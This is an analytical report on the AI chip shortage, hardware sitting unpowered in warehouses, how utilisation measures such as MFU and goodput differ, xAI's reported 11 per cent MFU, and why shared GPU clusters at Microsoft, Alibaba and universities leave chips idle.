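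A factory begun in 2026 could take until 2031 to reach full output if construction and the ramp-up both take as long as Wei says they can, so TSMC has to predict demand for chips five years ahead. When asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it too, and that investing without care would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.

The risk is greater because a chip factory is most profitable in its later years, once its equipment is fully depreciated and the cost of that equipment is no longer charged against profits. An analyst on TSMC's April call pointed out that the first N3 equipment, in use since late 2022, would reach that point by 2027. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said that margins are generally very high after that. If demand collapsed in a factory's fifth year, TSMC would lose the years when it expected to earn the most.

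Demand for memory chips fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut production to stop prices from falling further. A company that has just paid for unused factories will want strong evidence of demand before it builds more. While it waits, it earns very high margins on the chips it can already make.

Suppliers also have reasons to hurry. In July, a JPMorgan analyst told Wei that years of undersupply were not in TSMC's interest, presumably because customers would look elsewhere. Elon Musk has already announced his own chip-making project, Terafab, and Tesla has signed deals with Samsung. But Wei argued that customers cannot switch foundries easily because they have to design their products around the new foundry's process. He estimated that the whole change takes about five years.

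TSMC has committed a further $100 billion to Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. It gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC can therefore build more slowly if orders weaken, so the announced investment does not guarantee new capacity.

### Orders that exceed needs

Suppliers also hesitate to expand production because they suspect that their orders overstate demand. Suppose three AI companies each need 10,000 chips but expect to receive only half of what they order, so each orders 20,000. A supplier that can make 24,000 chips then has orders for 60,000. It appears to be 36,000 chips short, but its customers need only 6,000 more than it can make.

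Each company receives 8,000 chips and may order more next time. Once the supplier can make 30,000, every company has enough and cancels the rest of its order. Orders fall by half, even though the companies use as many chips as before. A supplier that had built factories for 60,000 chips would be left with half its capacity idle.

Wei described the same problem to analysts in July. He said he believed every customer was trying to tell him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". The chief executives who supply the forecasts are paid to be ambitious, and they cannot all win the market share they plan for. TSMC says it therefore checks the progress of AI data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

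Such checks can catch a customer who has no building, but they are less useful for catching one whose building will get power a year late. TSMC is also several steps removed from the final user, and it delivers its chips long before anyone tries to plug in the server.

Long reservations make a shortage last longer as well as look larger. A company that has booked chips from next year's output has little reason to give them up if its data centre falls behind schedule, because it might not get another place in the queue. Amazon used to pay for racks only once they were installed, but under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes possession of them before their destination is ready. Business Insider attributed the change to competition with other companies for NVIDIA GPUs and other components, according to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*.

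Ed Zitron, an analyst and prominent critic of the AI boom, accuses NVIDIA of "channel stuffing", which means pushing customers to take more goods than they can use so that the seller can record the sales early. TechRadar treats the accusation with considerable caution, and the evidence fits a simpler explanation. If Amazon expects to need the racks within a year and fears losing its place in line, it will accept them early without any pressure from NVIDIA. Either way, the racks spend months in a warehouse while another company may have power available for them.

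### Chips sold but not yet running

No public register lists which AI chips are running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To estimate how many were in use, it assumes a delay between sale and first use and counts only chips sold at least that long before. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million (80 per cent) would have been installed, powered and working, falling to about 12 million (60 per cent) with a delay of two quarters.

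A short delay has a large effect because the stock of chips is growing fast. When total sales triple in a year, a large share of all chips ever sold was sold in the last few months. If sales slowed, the share of chips in service would rise even if nobody installed them any faster.

The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. The later figure would suggest a delay of less than a quarter between sale and installation. The full delay could be longer, because NVIDIA may record a sale when it ships to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished system. CoreWeave's experience is also weak evidence about companies whose buildings have no power. Epoch AI presents a one-quarter delay as a reference scenario, so the 16 million figure is not a measurement.

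The assumed delay between a chip's sale and its first use affects other estimates too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 8.5 per cent of the chips sold, but 11 per cent of those running if the delay is one quarter and 14 per cent if it is two.

Internal emails reviewed by Business Insider make Amazon the best-documented case of a company lacking power for its chips. Amazon expected $5 billion of racks in August 2026. If each rack costs $4 million, they would contain about 90,000 GPUs and need up to 178 megawatts, before cooling. Infobae reported that at least one team had no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres. An Amazon manager said that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in west Texas that the company would have to build housing for construction workers to live in during the two- or three-year projects.

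Amazon rejected the suggestion that it had no overall deployment plan and called keeping finished hardware close to its destination "best business practice". IBTimes UK notes that the emails do not show that all of the racks are idle. Some may have spent only a few weeks in a warehouse.

Zitron estimated in September 2026 that $200–300 billion of chips across the industry could be in storage or without power. A rough check using Amazon's figures gives a much lower total. If Amazon took early delivery of $5 billion of racks in August and $3 billion in each month after that, and kept them all in storage until the end of the year, it would have $17 billion of racks in storage, or about 8 per cent of the $220 billion it planned to invest in 2026. Epoch AI expects the whole industry's AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year, so if other companies stored the same share, the total would be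 near $80 billion. This check could miss hardware that Amazon stored before August or bought by other routes, and Amazon's $220 billion includes spending unrelated to AI.

Zitron's range is more plausible if it includes chips on their way into service. If chips and servers account for 60 per cent of the $1 trillion (also an assumption), companies buy about $50 billion of them a month, and $200–300 billion equals four to six months of purchases. Epoch AI's longer delay of two quarters would produce a similar backlog. In that case, most of the hardware would be in transit or awaiting installation, and a lack of power would be holding up only part of it.

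Amazon's published accounts don't show how much of its new equipment is in use. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $18.2 billion in the year to June 2025 to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, mostly because it spent more on property and equipment. That spending can include servers still in a warehouse. But revenue at its cloud business grew by 37 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to $42.2 billion, which would be hard to achieve if most of the new equipment were idle.

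The backlog could grow because Amazon and NVIDIA plan to deploy two million more GPUs in Amazon's data centres during 2027 and 2028. If the GPUs came in GB300 racks, they would need almost 4 gigawatts at full power, not counting cooling.

### How long the shortage could last

Suppliers expect a long shortage. In January Wei hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029. In July he called the gap "very big" and said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he was not sure whether demand would dip before then. The chairman of SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that memory would stay scarce until 2030 and that wafer supply was about 20 per cent short of demand.

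These companies know their construction schedules better than anyone, so their supply forecasts deserve considerable weight. Their demand forecasts deserve less, because they rely on what customers tell them and the companies benefit when customers believe they must order early. Still, the record counts in their favour. In *TSMC surges on AI chip demand* (Hill, 2025), Wei was already "trying very hard to narrow the gap". A year later, TSMC's quarterly revenue had grown by about a third, and Wei said the gap was still very large.

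A glut is also possible. Factories that companies began building during the shortage will open at around the same time, from 2027 to 2029. If customers have ordered more chips than they need, they will cancel some of those orders just as the new capacity arrives. Stored racks could add to the surplus, because a single new grid connection can bring thousands of GPUs into service. The drop in Blackwell rents in November 2026 showed that prices can fall when a few hundred megawatts come onto the market together.

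Funding for AI chips may run out before demand for computing. Epoch AI calculates that AI investment near $1 trillion a year is almost 1 per cent of world output and uses up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers that lead the spending. An Amazon infrastructure manager expected free cash flow from the company's AI business to remain deeply negative for another couple of years. If investors or boards lose patience, orders for new chips could drop quickly, leaving factories with spare capacity while users of existing chips still faced limits.

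TSMC can do little to increase wafer supply before 2028, but its customers can cut their orders within months. If the shortage ends before 2028, the most likely cause is weaker demand. The shortage could return if demand then recovered, because suppliers would probably have postponed the factories needed to meet that demand.

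## What utilisation means and how it sets effective capacity

News reports use "utilisation" for several different measures of how busy chips are, so two accurate figures for the same chips can differ by a factor of ten.

### From purchased chips to useful arithmetic

Owners lose capacity at four points between buying chips and getting useful arithmetic from them. The in-service share is the fraction of purchased chips that are installed, powered and working. The allocation rate is the fraction of in-service chips that the owner has assigned to a job or customer.

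Goodput is the share of a job's running time that advances the job. If a cluster crashes at noon and engineers restart from a copy of the model saved at eleven, the hour of lost work doesn't count, and neither does the restart time. The last measure, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the arithmetic the model needs per second divided by the rated peak of the chips assigned to it.

Effective capacity is the useful FLOP/s left after all four losses. Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s:

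| Measure | What it divides | Example | Capacity left, in H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-service share | Working chips ÷ purchased chips | 90% | 90,000 |
| Allocation rate | Assigned chips ÷ working chips | 90% | 81,000 |
| Goodput | Time that advances the job ÷ the job's running time | 95% | 76,950 |
| MFU | Arithmetic the model needs per second ÷ rated peak of assigned chips | 40% | 30,780 |

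The company has 81,000 chips assigned to jobs, and together they do as much useful arithmetic as 30,780 would at full rated speed. The bottom row doesn't mean that only 30,780 of them are working.

At the dense 16-bit rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 100,000 H100s have a rated speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The company gets about 31 per cent of that, or 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which adds up to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If MFU is 11 per cent and nothing else changes, the total drops to 6.5 × 10²⁵. The same chips can therefore deliver more or less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which matters for laws that attach duties to training compute. Both totals cover all the company's jobs, so any single model would receive less.

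The company would need about 364,000 chips instead of 100,000 to make up for the lower MFU. Raising the allocation rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add only 11 per cent to its output.

A company that rents chips pays for every hour it holds them, however little it uses them. In March 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $2.35 an hour. At that rate, 81,000 chips cost about $411 million for 90 days. Each 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work costs about $17 million at 40 per cent MFU and $63 million at 11 per cent.

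### How to calculate MFU

The formula is:

MFU = (model FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

A developer already has all four numbers. The model's size determines the FLOP per token, the training software logs the tokens per second, and the chip's datasheet gives the peak. For example, a dense model with 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 100 billion, or 6 × 10¹¹, FLOP for each training token. If 10,000 H100s process 6.6 million tokens a second, they do 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of useful work out of a possible 9.9 × 10¹⁸, so MFU is 40 per cent. At 1.8 million tokens a second, MFU would be 11 per cent.

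The numerator of the formula counts only the arithmetic the model needs, which can be less than the chips perform. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needs. Chips doing arithmetic at 53 per cent of their peak would then have an MFU of 40 per cent.

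Utilisation depends on which peak rate the analyst divides by. NVIDIA's headline rate for the H100 assumes sparsity and is twice the rate without it, so using the headline rate would lower a utilisation of 40 per cent to 20 per cent. The peak should also match the number format used in training, since the H100 is rated twice as fast for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit.

No real training run reaches 100 per cent utilisation. The rated peak assumes that every arithmetic block on the chip completes a full load of multiplications on every clock tick. But some steps in a model, such as rescaling the outputs of a layer, involve little arithmetic and a lot of memory access. Chips also have to exchange results, and engineers can overlap only part of that exchange with other work. A chip near its power limit may also slow its clock, which lowers its real maximum below the datasheet figure. Better engineering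 therefore couldn't recover all of the 60 per cent of capacity left unused by a run at 40 per cent utilisation.

### Chips that look busy

Most monitoring tools display device utilisation, the percentage of time in which a chip is active at all, regardless of how much of it is in use. An H100 has 132 processing units, and a program that keeps just one of them running all day can produce a reading of 100 per cent while the other 131 are idle.

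A low reading is more informative, because a chip that shows no activity for an hour really is idle. NVIDIA's engineers used device utilisation this way on the company's research clusters to find jobs that held GPUs without using them. Some were stuck, and others were interactive sessions that someone had forgotten to close. The engineers wrote software to end such jobs, which helped to cut this waste from about 5.5 per cent to 1 per cent. They plan to switch to a more precise measure of activity.

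The company also ranked the kinds of waste it saw on these clusters. Broken GPUs and healthy GPUs without a job were both uncommon. Jobs that held GPUs but left them idle were moderately common. The most common problem was jobs that used their GPUs inefficiently, which neither an allocation rate nor device utilisation would show.

Idle time inside jobs can be much larger than NVIDIA's 1 per cent. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 GPUs at a university once a second for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs were active for 61 per cent of the time the jobs held them. They had no program loaded for 24 per cent of the time, and a loaded program was doing almost nothing for the other 15 per cent. If a cluster like this had an allocation rate of 90 per cent, its working chips would be active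 only 55 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of "idle". NVIDIA counted a job as idle only after an hour without activity, so a job that paused for 50 minutes out of every hour would never count. The university study counted pauses of five seconds or more, but it set a low threshold for activity: a GPU was active if any one of its arithmetic or memory readings reached 5 per cent. The university's mix of experiments and short jobs probably produces more idle time than the jobs on a large company's training cluster, and only 24 of its GPUs were H100s.

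Electricity consumption can also mislead an outsider trying to judge how heavily a cluster is used. In one job that Lei and colleagues examined, a GPU drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, and about 35 watts after the program had ended. Across the cluster, the GPUs used 42 per cent of the energy they would have used at full rated power, but this figure doesn't convert into any of the utilisation measures.

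Employees can also inflate device utilisation. In August 2026 Musk reportedly warned SpaceX staff that he could dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs (IBTimes UK, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*). If managers enforced such a rule by measuring device utilisation, an engineer could comply by running a pointless program. MFU is harder to fake because it rises only when the model processes tokens faster.

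### When the percentages can be multiplied

An analyst can multiply the four percentages only if each is a share of what remains after the previous one. In the example, the allocation rate is a share of the chips in service. If the company instead reported assigning 81 per cent of all the chips it bought, that figure would already account for the chips not in service, and multiplying it by the in-service share would subtract them twice.

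Double counting happens more often with goodput and MFU. An engineer may measure MFU only while training is running normally, or may divide the run's total useful arithmetic by the most its chips could have done from the first day to the last. The second method already includes time lost to crashes and restarts. With 95 per cent goodput, a run that reaches 40 per cent MFU during normal training averages 38 per cent from start to finish. Multiplying 38 per cent by 95 per cent again gives 36 per cent, which is too low because it subtracts the lost time twice.

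In the university data, the same idle time yields different percentages depending on the denominator. Lei and colleagues report that GPUs sat idle with a program loaded for 15 per cent of the time that jobs held them, or almost 20 per cent of the time that a program was loaded.

When a company owns a mix of chips, the analyst should also count in H100-equivalents. Suppose it has 50,000 H100s, all in use, and 50,000 A100s, all unassigned. Its allocation rate is 50 per cent by number of chips but about 76 per cent in H100-equivalents, because the A100 is much slower.

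### The xAI memo

Musk's AI developer xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, became the best-known case of low utilisation that spring. The company had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI's MFU had been around 11 per cent in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive and xAI's new president, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low". Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reports that he planned to improve it significantly within two months.

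All of xAI's GPUs could have been running day and night with an MFU of 11 per cent, because MFU doesn't measure how many chips are in use. Some coverage misread the figure that way. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, wrote that xAI could use only the equivalent of 60,000 of its GPUs. By that reasoning, a well-run developer with an MFU of 40 per cent would be using fewer than half of its chips.

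It is more useful to compare xAI's utilisation with that of other developers than with the rated peak. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40 per cent, and called 11 per cent appallingly low. If 40 per cent is a realistic standard, xAI's 500,000 GPUs did as much useful arithmetic as about 137,500 would have done at that rate. That is still a very large loss, but smaller than the headline implies. Mujtaba also gives 43 per cent for Meta and 46 per cent for Google, but cites no source and does not make clear whether the figures describe whole fleets or single training runs.

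The reports do not specify which chips or hours the 11 per cent figure covers. It may describe only one large training run, or it may be an average over all of xAI's GPUs, including idle ones. The Information suggests the latter by explaining that training is "bursty", with quiet periods while researchers study their results and decide what to try next. These pauses would not lower the MFU of any individual run, so they can explain the 11 per cent only if it includes idle time.

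If xAI's training runs themselves had an MFU of 11 per cent, the company needed better software and networks. If the 11 per cent was an average that included idle chips, the runs could have had a normal MFU of 40 per cent, with the chips busy just over a quarter of the time. In that case, xAI mainly needed more work for its chips, or other companies to rent them.

There is some evidence both that xAI's training runs were slow and that its chips sat idle. Nicolls complained about training performance, which points to slow runs. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with delays between sites, an ageing network and mixed generations of chips. As evidence of idle chips, IBTimes UK says that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, reportedly used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025, though it doesn't say how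 anyone measured this. Most likely, the training runs were slow and idle chips lowered average utilisation further, but the public evidence can't show how much each contributed.

Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Mujtaba describes it as a combination of H100s and H200s, which would make 550,000 GPUs equal to 550,000 H100s in rated speed. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX said in April its GPUs had the combined processing power of a million H100s, and adds that xAI also used more advanced chips. If the fleet did equal a million H100s, an MFU of 11 per cent across it would deliver 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is almost three times the effective capacity of the company in the example with 100,000 H100s and an MFU of 40 per cent, so a developer with enough chips can have more effective capacity than a rival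 that uses its chips more efficiently.

The memo also set a target of 50 per cent MFU within a few months, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site citing The Information. Mujtaba reports the same target without a date. The target was ambitious because xAI's MFU was only about a quarter of the level its rivals found difficult to reach, and 50 per cent was well above that level.

Soon afterwards SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to relax customers' Claude usage limits. The lease brought the site's allocation rate to 100 per cent from SpaceX's point of view, but it may not have raised its MFU, because serving customers uses chips very differently from training.

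### Text generation

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory (or, in a sparse model, those it needs for that token), and it does only about 2 FLOP per parameter.

A dense model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so it fits on one H100. The chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, enough to read the whole model about 56 times. Because generating each token for a single user requires one full read, the chip can generate at most 56 tokens a second for that user. This takes about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, an MFU of 0.3 per cent. Yet the chip is fully allocated, its device utilisation would be close to 100 per cent, and its memory is running at full speed. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate tokens no faster, so its MFU would be half as high.

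Operators improve on this by serving many users together, since the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. With 32 users, the same H100 could write up to 1,800 tokens a second and reach an MFU of 11 per cent, the same figure that embarrassed xAI. Real systems fall short of this limit because the chip also has to store and read the earlier part of every conversation, and the storage restricts how many users can share a chip. Reading a user's prompt is more efficient than writing the reply because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens at once.

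MFU is therefore a poor way to judge a chip that serves users. It would be fairer to measure tokens per second at an acceptable speed for each user, or the share of memory bandwidth in use. A company's average MFU is hard to interpret for the same reason. If half of its chips train at 40 per cent and half serve users at 5 per cent, the average is 22.5 per cent, even if both groups are well run. If the memo included any chips that were serving Grok, they would have lowered xAI's figure.

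Training by reinforcement learning has the same problem. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The chips spend part of this training generating text, so its MFU will usually be lower than that of training on existing text, and developers that do a lot of it will look less efficient.

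### Models that use only some of their parameters

Engineers call such models sparse. A small part of the model selects which blocks of parameters, called experts, process each token, and the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. This sparsity is unrelated to the pattern of zeros behind NVIDIA's higher speed rating.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them per token. Training takes 6 × 50 billion, or 3 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token. If 10,000 H100s process 5 million tokens a second, MFU is 15 per cent. Counting all the parameters would give 303 per cent, which is impossible. The same mistake is harder to notice in a model that uses half its parameters per token, because it would turn a true MFU of 20 per cent into a believable 40 per cent.

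Analysts also differ over which arithmetic to count, so they may calculate different MFUs for the same run. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter leaves out the arithmetic a model does to compare each token with earlier ones. This adds little for short texts but can add a lot for very long documents.

Training can even be faster at a lower MFU. A dense model with 200 billion parameters might train at 40 per cent MFU, and a sparse model that uses 50 billion parameters per token at 20 per cent. The sparse model needs a quarter as much arithmetic per token, so even at half the MFU it processes text twice as fast on the same chips. It may learn less from each token, however, which MFU does not measure.

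Researchers often use "effective compute" to mean training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using it counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute compared with the old method. KOCPC uses the term differently, saying that a low MFU reduced the effective compute of xAI's 550,000 GPUs to that of about 60,000. Effective capacity counts only the useful arithmetic that chips deliver, so a better algorithm changes it only if it also changes how efficiently the chips run.

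## Why shared GPU clusters leave chips idle

Most organisations with more than a few AI servers share them among many users. Each user submits jobs, and a program called a scheduler decides when a job starts and on which chips. A cluster like this can have a long queue and many idle chips on the same day, because some free chips don't suit the queued jobs and some jobs hold chips that they barely use.

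### Twenty free chips and a job that needs sixteen

Suppose a cluster has ten servers with eight GPUs each, and every server is running three small jobs that use two GPUs each. That leaves two GPUs free on each server, or 20 in total. A user then submits a training job that needs 16.

The training job needs all 16 GPUs at the same time, and it would run best on two whole servers because the links between GPUs are fastest within a server. But no server is empty. The scheduler can wait until two servers are free, or it can start the job immediately on eight servers, using two GPUs on each.

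If the scheduler holds free chips for a large job, they sit idle until it has enough. If it gives them to small jobs instead, the large job may wait indefinitely. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft's scheduler handled this in late 2017. The scheduler collected free GPUs for two or three minutes, and if it couldn't get enough for the job, it released them and tried again two minutes later. After a fixed number of failures, it accepted GPUs that were further apart.

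Spreading a job across more servers makes it slower. In Microsoft's records, 16-GPU jobs kept their chips active 44 per cent of the time on two servers but only 29 per cent on eight. If speed fell in proportion, the job in the example would take about 50 per cent longer. Microsoft's engineers also measured speed directly by training an image-recognition model on two GPUs. The model processed 115 images a second with both GPUs in one server and 98 with them in different servers. The rate fell to 74 when other jobs used the same servers and network.

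This problem, called fragmentation, was common at Microsoft. Even when a third of all GPUs were free, fewer than 4.5 per cent of servers were completely empty. Among jobs that needed at least two GPUs, fragmentation caused about 80 per cent of the waiting time. Most of the rest occurred because a team had used up its quota.

Larger clusters have the same problem. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied six months of records from 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 Alibaba departments. Each network switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and a job that stays under one switch can exchange data 27 per cent faster. There were enough free A100s for eight 128-GPU jobs, but no single switch had the 128 free A100s needed for even one.

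A job also can't use a free GPU if that GPU's server has too few free CPU cores to prepare the data. Together, this shortage and fragmentation ruled out 5 per cent of Alibaba's idle GPUs for a request of one GPU and eight cores, and 28 per cent, or about 9,000 chips, for a request of eight GPUs and 128 cores. More than 99 per cent of jobs specify a GPU model, which narrows the choice further.

### Chips that jobs hold but barely use

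A company that runs a model for customers needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour. If it needs 100 GPUs in the evening and 50 on average, and keeps 20 spare in case of failures, it holds 120 and uses an average of 42 per cent of them. Alibaba's departments reserve GPUs for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events, and around midnight their idle standby capacity can reach 10,000 GPU-hours. Even while running, the typical program serving users at Alibaba keeps only 6 per cent of a GPU's processing units active.

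Most schedulers assign whole GPUs, however small the job. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured activity ten times a second on 319 A100s at Princeton University for ten days in autumn 2024. Average activity across the cluster was 29 per cent. Half of the jobs kept less than 5 per cent of the processing units active on average, but this figure overstates the waste because many jobs were tiny. About 14 per cent of all jobs lasted less than a minute and never used the GPU, and together they took up 0.02 per cent of the reserved GPU time.

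Princeton's researchers still had to queue, with a median wait of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Users' poor estimates of running time made the queue worse. A scheduler can fit a short job into a gap before a large one starts, but only if the job's estimated running time fits the gap. Only about a fifth of estimates were within a factor of two of the real running time.

A running job can also leave its GPU idle while it does other work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where researchers regularly tested unfinished models. In one test, a model wrote short programs. Loading the model and data took 29.5 per cent of the job's time, and running the programs to see if they worked took another 19 per cent, so the GPU was generating text for only about half of the job. These tests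 also waited longest in the queue, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for training.

Interactive sessions are even less efficient. At Alibaba, developers' sessions ran longer than any other kind of job and used their chips least, because a GPU sits idle while its user reads or writes code.

At the university where Lei and colleagues recorded 756 GPUs, 48 per cent of pauses followed a data transfer between the GPU and the rest of its server, and 17 per cent followed network or storage traffic. Pauses with a program still loaded accounted for 10 per cent of the energy that jobs consumed. The share was 6 per cent for training and 48 per cent for long-running services that answered users' requests, because those programs stay loaded between requests.

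Some jobs receive chips but never start. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analysed 40 million attempts to run a job in the Alibaba records. In 52.7 per cent of them, the server never finished loading and starting the software. This is a share of attempts, not of GPU time, and a failed attempt may hold a GPU for much less time than a successful one. About 80 per cent of the attempts were batch jobs meant to run models without a user waiting. Only 42 per cent of these became ready to run, compared with 92 per cent of training jobs. Most attempts also had low priority, so more important jobs may have displaced some before they could start.

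### Why the measurements differ so much

*MLaaS in the Wild* describes an older Alibaba cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs. Its median GPU utilisation was 4 per cent, compared with 99 per cent on the newer of Shanghai AI Laboratory's two clusters.

| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October–December 2017 | Thousands | Mean device utilisation of assigned chips | 52% |
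| Alibaba, older cluster | Two months in 2020 | Over 6,000 | Median device utilisation | 4% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, newer cluster | March–August 2023 | 2,416 | Median device utilisation | 99% |
| Princeton | Ten days in autumn 2024 | 319 | Mean share of processing units active | 29% |
| Alibaba, newer cluster | Six months in 2025 | 155,410 | Allocation rate | 93% |
| University cluster studied by Lei and colleagues | February–March 2026 | 756 | Active share of the time that jobs of two hours or more held chips | 61% |

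Differences in workload explain most of the gap between 4 and 99 per cent utilisation. Alibaba's older cluster ran many small models, often several on one GPU. On the newer cluster in Shanghai, training large language models took 94 per cent of GPU time, and GPU utilisation was usually either 0 or 100 per cent.

Shanghai wasted more of its capacity than the 99 per cent figure suggests, because device utilisation overstates how much of a chip is busy and counts work that later proves useless. About 40 per cent of jobs on the laboratory's two clusters failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30 per cent of GPU resources. Some of the remainder was still useful, since a crashed training run can resume from a saved copy.

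In their Microsoft study, Jeon and colleagues concluded that about 48 per cent of the cycles of GPUs in use were wasted. Their tools could not measure how much of a chip was active, so they called their utilisation figure an upper bound, and the waste may have been higher. The study also predates large language models, so it is better evidence of how fragmentation works than of how much capacity clusters waste today.

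Alibaba's newer records exclude the initial training of its largest models, which usually happens on separate clusters, so none of these studies provides a typical idle rate for frontier training.

### Where the 95 per cent claim comes from

In the TechRadar opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, Sherman (2026) contrasts idle corporate GPUs with startups that can't get any. The 95 per cent figure appears to come from the 5 per cent average utilisation that Cast AI reported.

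If 100 GPUs are each active for 5 per cent of the day, their average utilisation is 5 per cent, so that average doesn't mean that 95 per cent of GPUs go unused.

The waste measured in Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) may also be higher than is typical. The report covers clusters that run Kubernetes, a common program for assigning work to servers, and Cast AI collected all the data before the clusters' owners turned on its automation features. The sample therefore seems to consist of organisations that later used Cast AI's product, and companies that seek help with cloud costs probably waste more than most. Cast AI measured GPUs for the first time in this edition, according to Gil (2026), in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization*, so the data can't show whether the waste is growing.

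Cast AI (2026), which sells a remedy for this waste, called the clusters "non-optimized" in its press release. Refresh Miami's *Cast AI is tackling the $30 million problem* reports that the company is worth more than $1 billion. Laurent Gil of Cast AI told the site that 1,000 such GPUs cost $30 million a year.

The low figure is still believable for companies that mostly run small models for their own customers. It is close to the 6 per cent that Li and colleagues found for similar work at Alibaba, although the two measures may differ. Poor management probably contributes too. HackerNoon's *Nearly Half of Enterprises Waste Millions on Underutilized GPU Capacity* reports a survey in which 44 per cent of large companies assigned GPUs by hand or had no coherent plan for managing them. The survey came from ClearML, which sells GPU-management software.

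### Ways to recover idle chips

An operator can put several jobs on one GPU by running them together or by dividing the chip into fixed parts. Sharing would suit Princeton, where more than 70 per cent of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. It works less well for large language models, which often fill the memory even when the processing units are lightly used. Jobs on the same chip also slow one another down. These two problems are why Alibaba's users rarely share GPUs, even though the cluster allows it. Jobs can also interfere with one another when they share only a server. When Alibaba put jobs that need no GPU on its GPU servers, GPU activity in the busier training jobs fell by as much as 18 per cent.

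Alibaba recovers more capacity through preemption, stopping a less important job when a more important one needs its chips. Departments can temporarily release GPUs they have reserved and get them back on demand, while other users rent them at a discount in the meantime. High-priority jobs alone take up 68 per cent of Alibaba's GPUs, and low-priority jobs raise the share of GPUs allocated to 93 per cent, a difference of almost 39,000 chips. That probably overstates the gain, since some low-priority users would have paid full price without the discount.

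Jobs stopped by preemption lose any work they haven't saved. Almost all of Alibaba's batch inference runs at low priority, but for 94 per cent of training jobs, users pay for guaranteed chips.

Defragmentation moves running jobs to create empty servers. In the 16-GPU example, the scheduler could clear two servers by moving their six small jobs to the free pairs of GPUs on six other servers. The large job could then start on the two empty servers, and four GPUs would still be free elsewhere. If every server had instead held one six-GPU job, no job could have moved to another server.

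Finding the best way to move jobs between servers takes too long in a large cluster. Li and colleagues needed about five minutes to solve the problem exactly for 25 servers and two days for 100. Alibaba therefore divides its servers into groups of 500 and uses a faster, approximate method, which finds a set of moves in under two minutes. Alibaba starts a new copy of each job before stopping the old one, so users notice no interruption. When the researchers replayed two months of records, the method reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2 per cent. The method can't move everything, because users have marked 40 per cent of tasks as too important to disturb.

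A scheduler can also hold back jobs that will probably fail to start. Zhang and Liao trained a model to predict this from nine facts about each job, such as its type and GPU model. When they replayed the Alibaba records and admitted the most promising jobs first, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 44 to 27 per cent. The gain was only 2.4 percentage points when users requested as many GPUs as the cluster had, but almost 30 points when they requested two and a half times as many. The replay also assumed that a job's position in the queue doesn't affect whether it starts, which only a live test could confirm.

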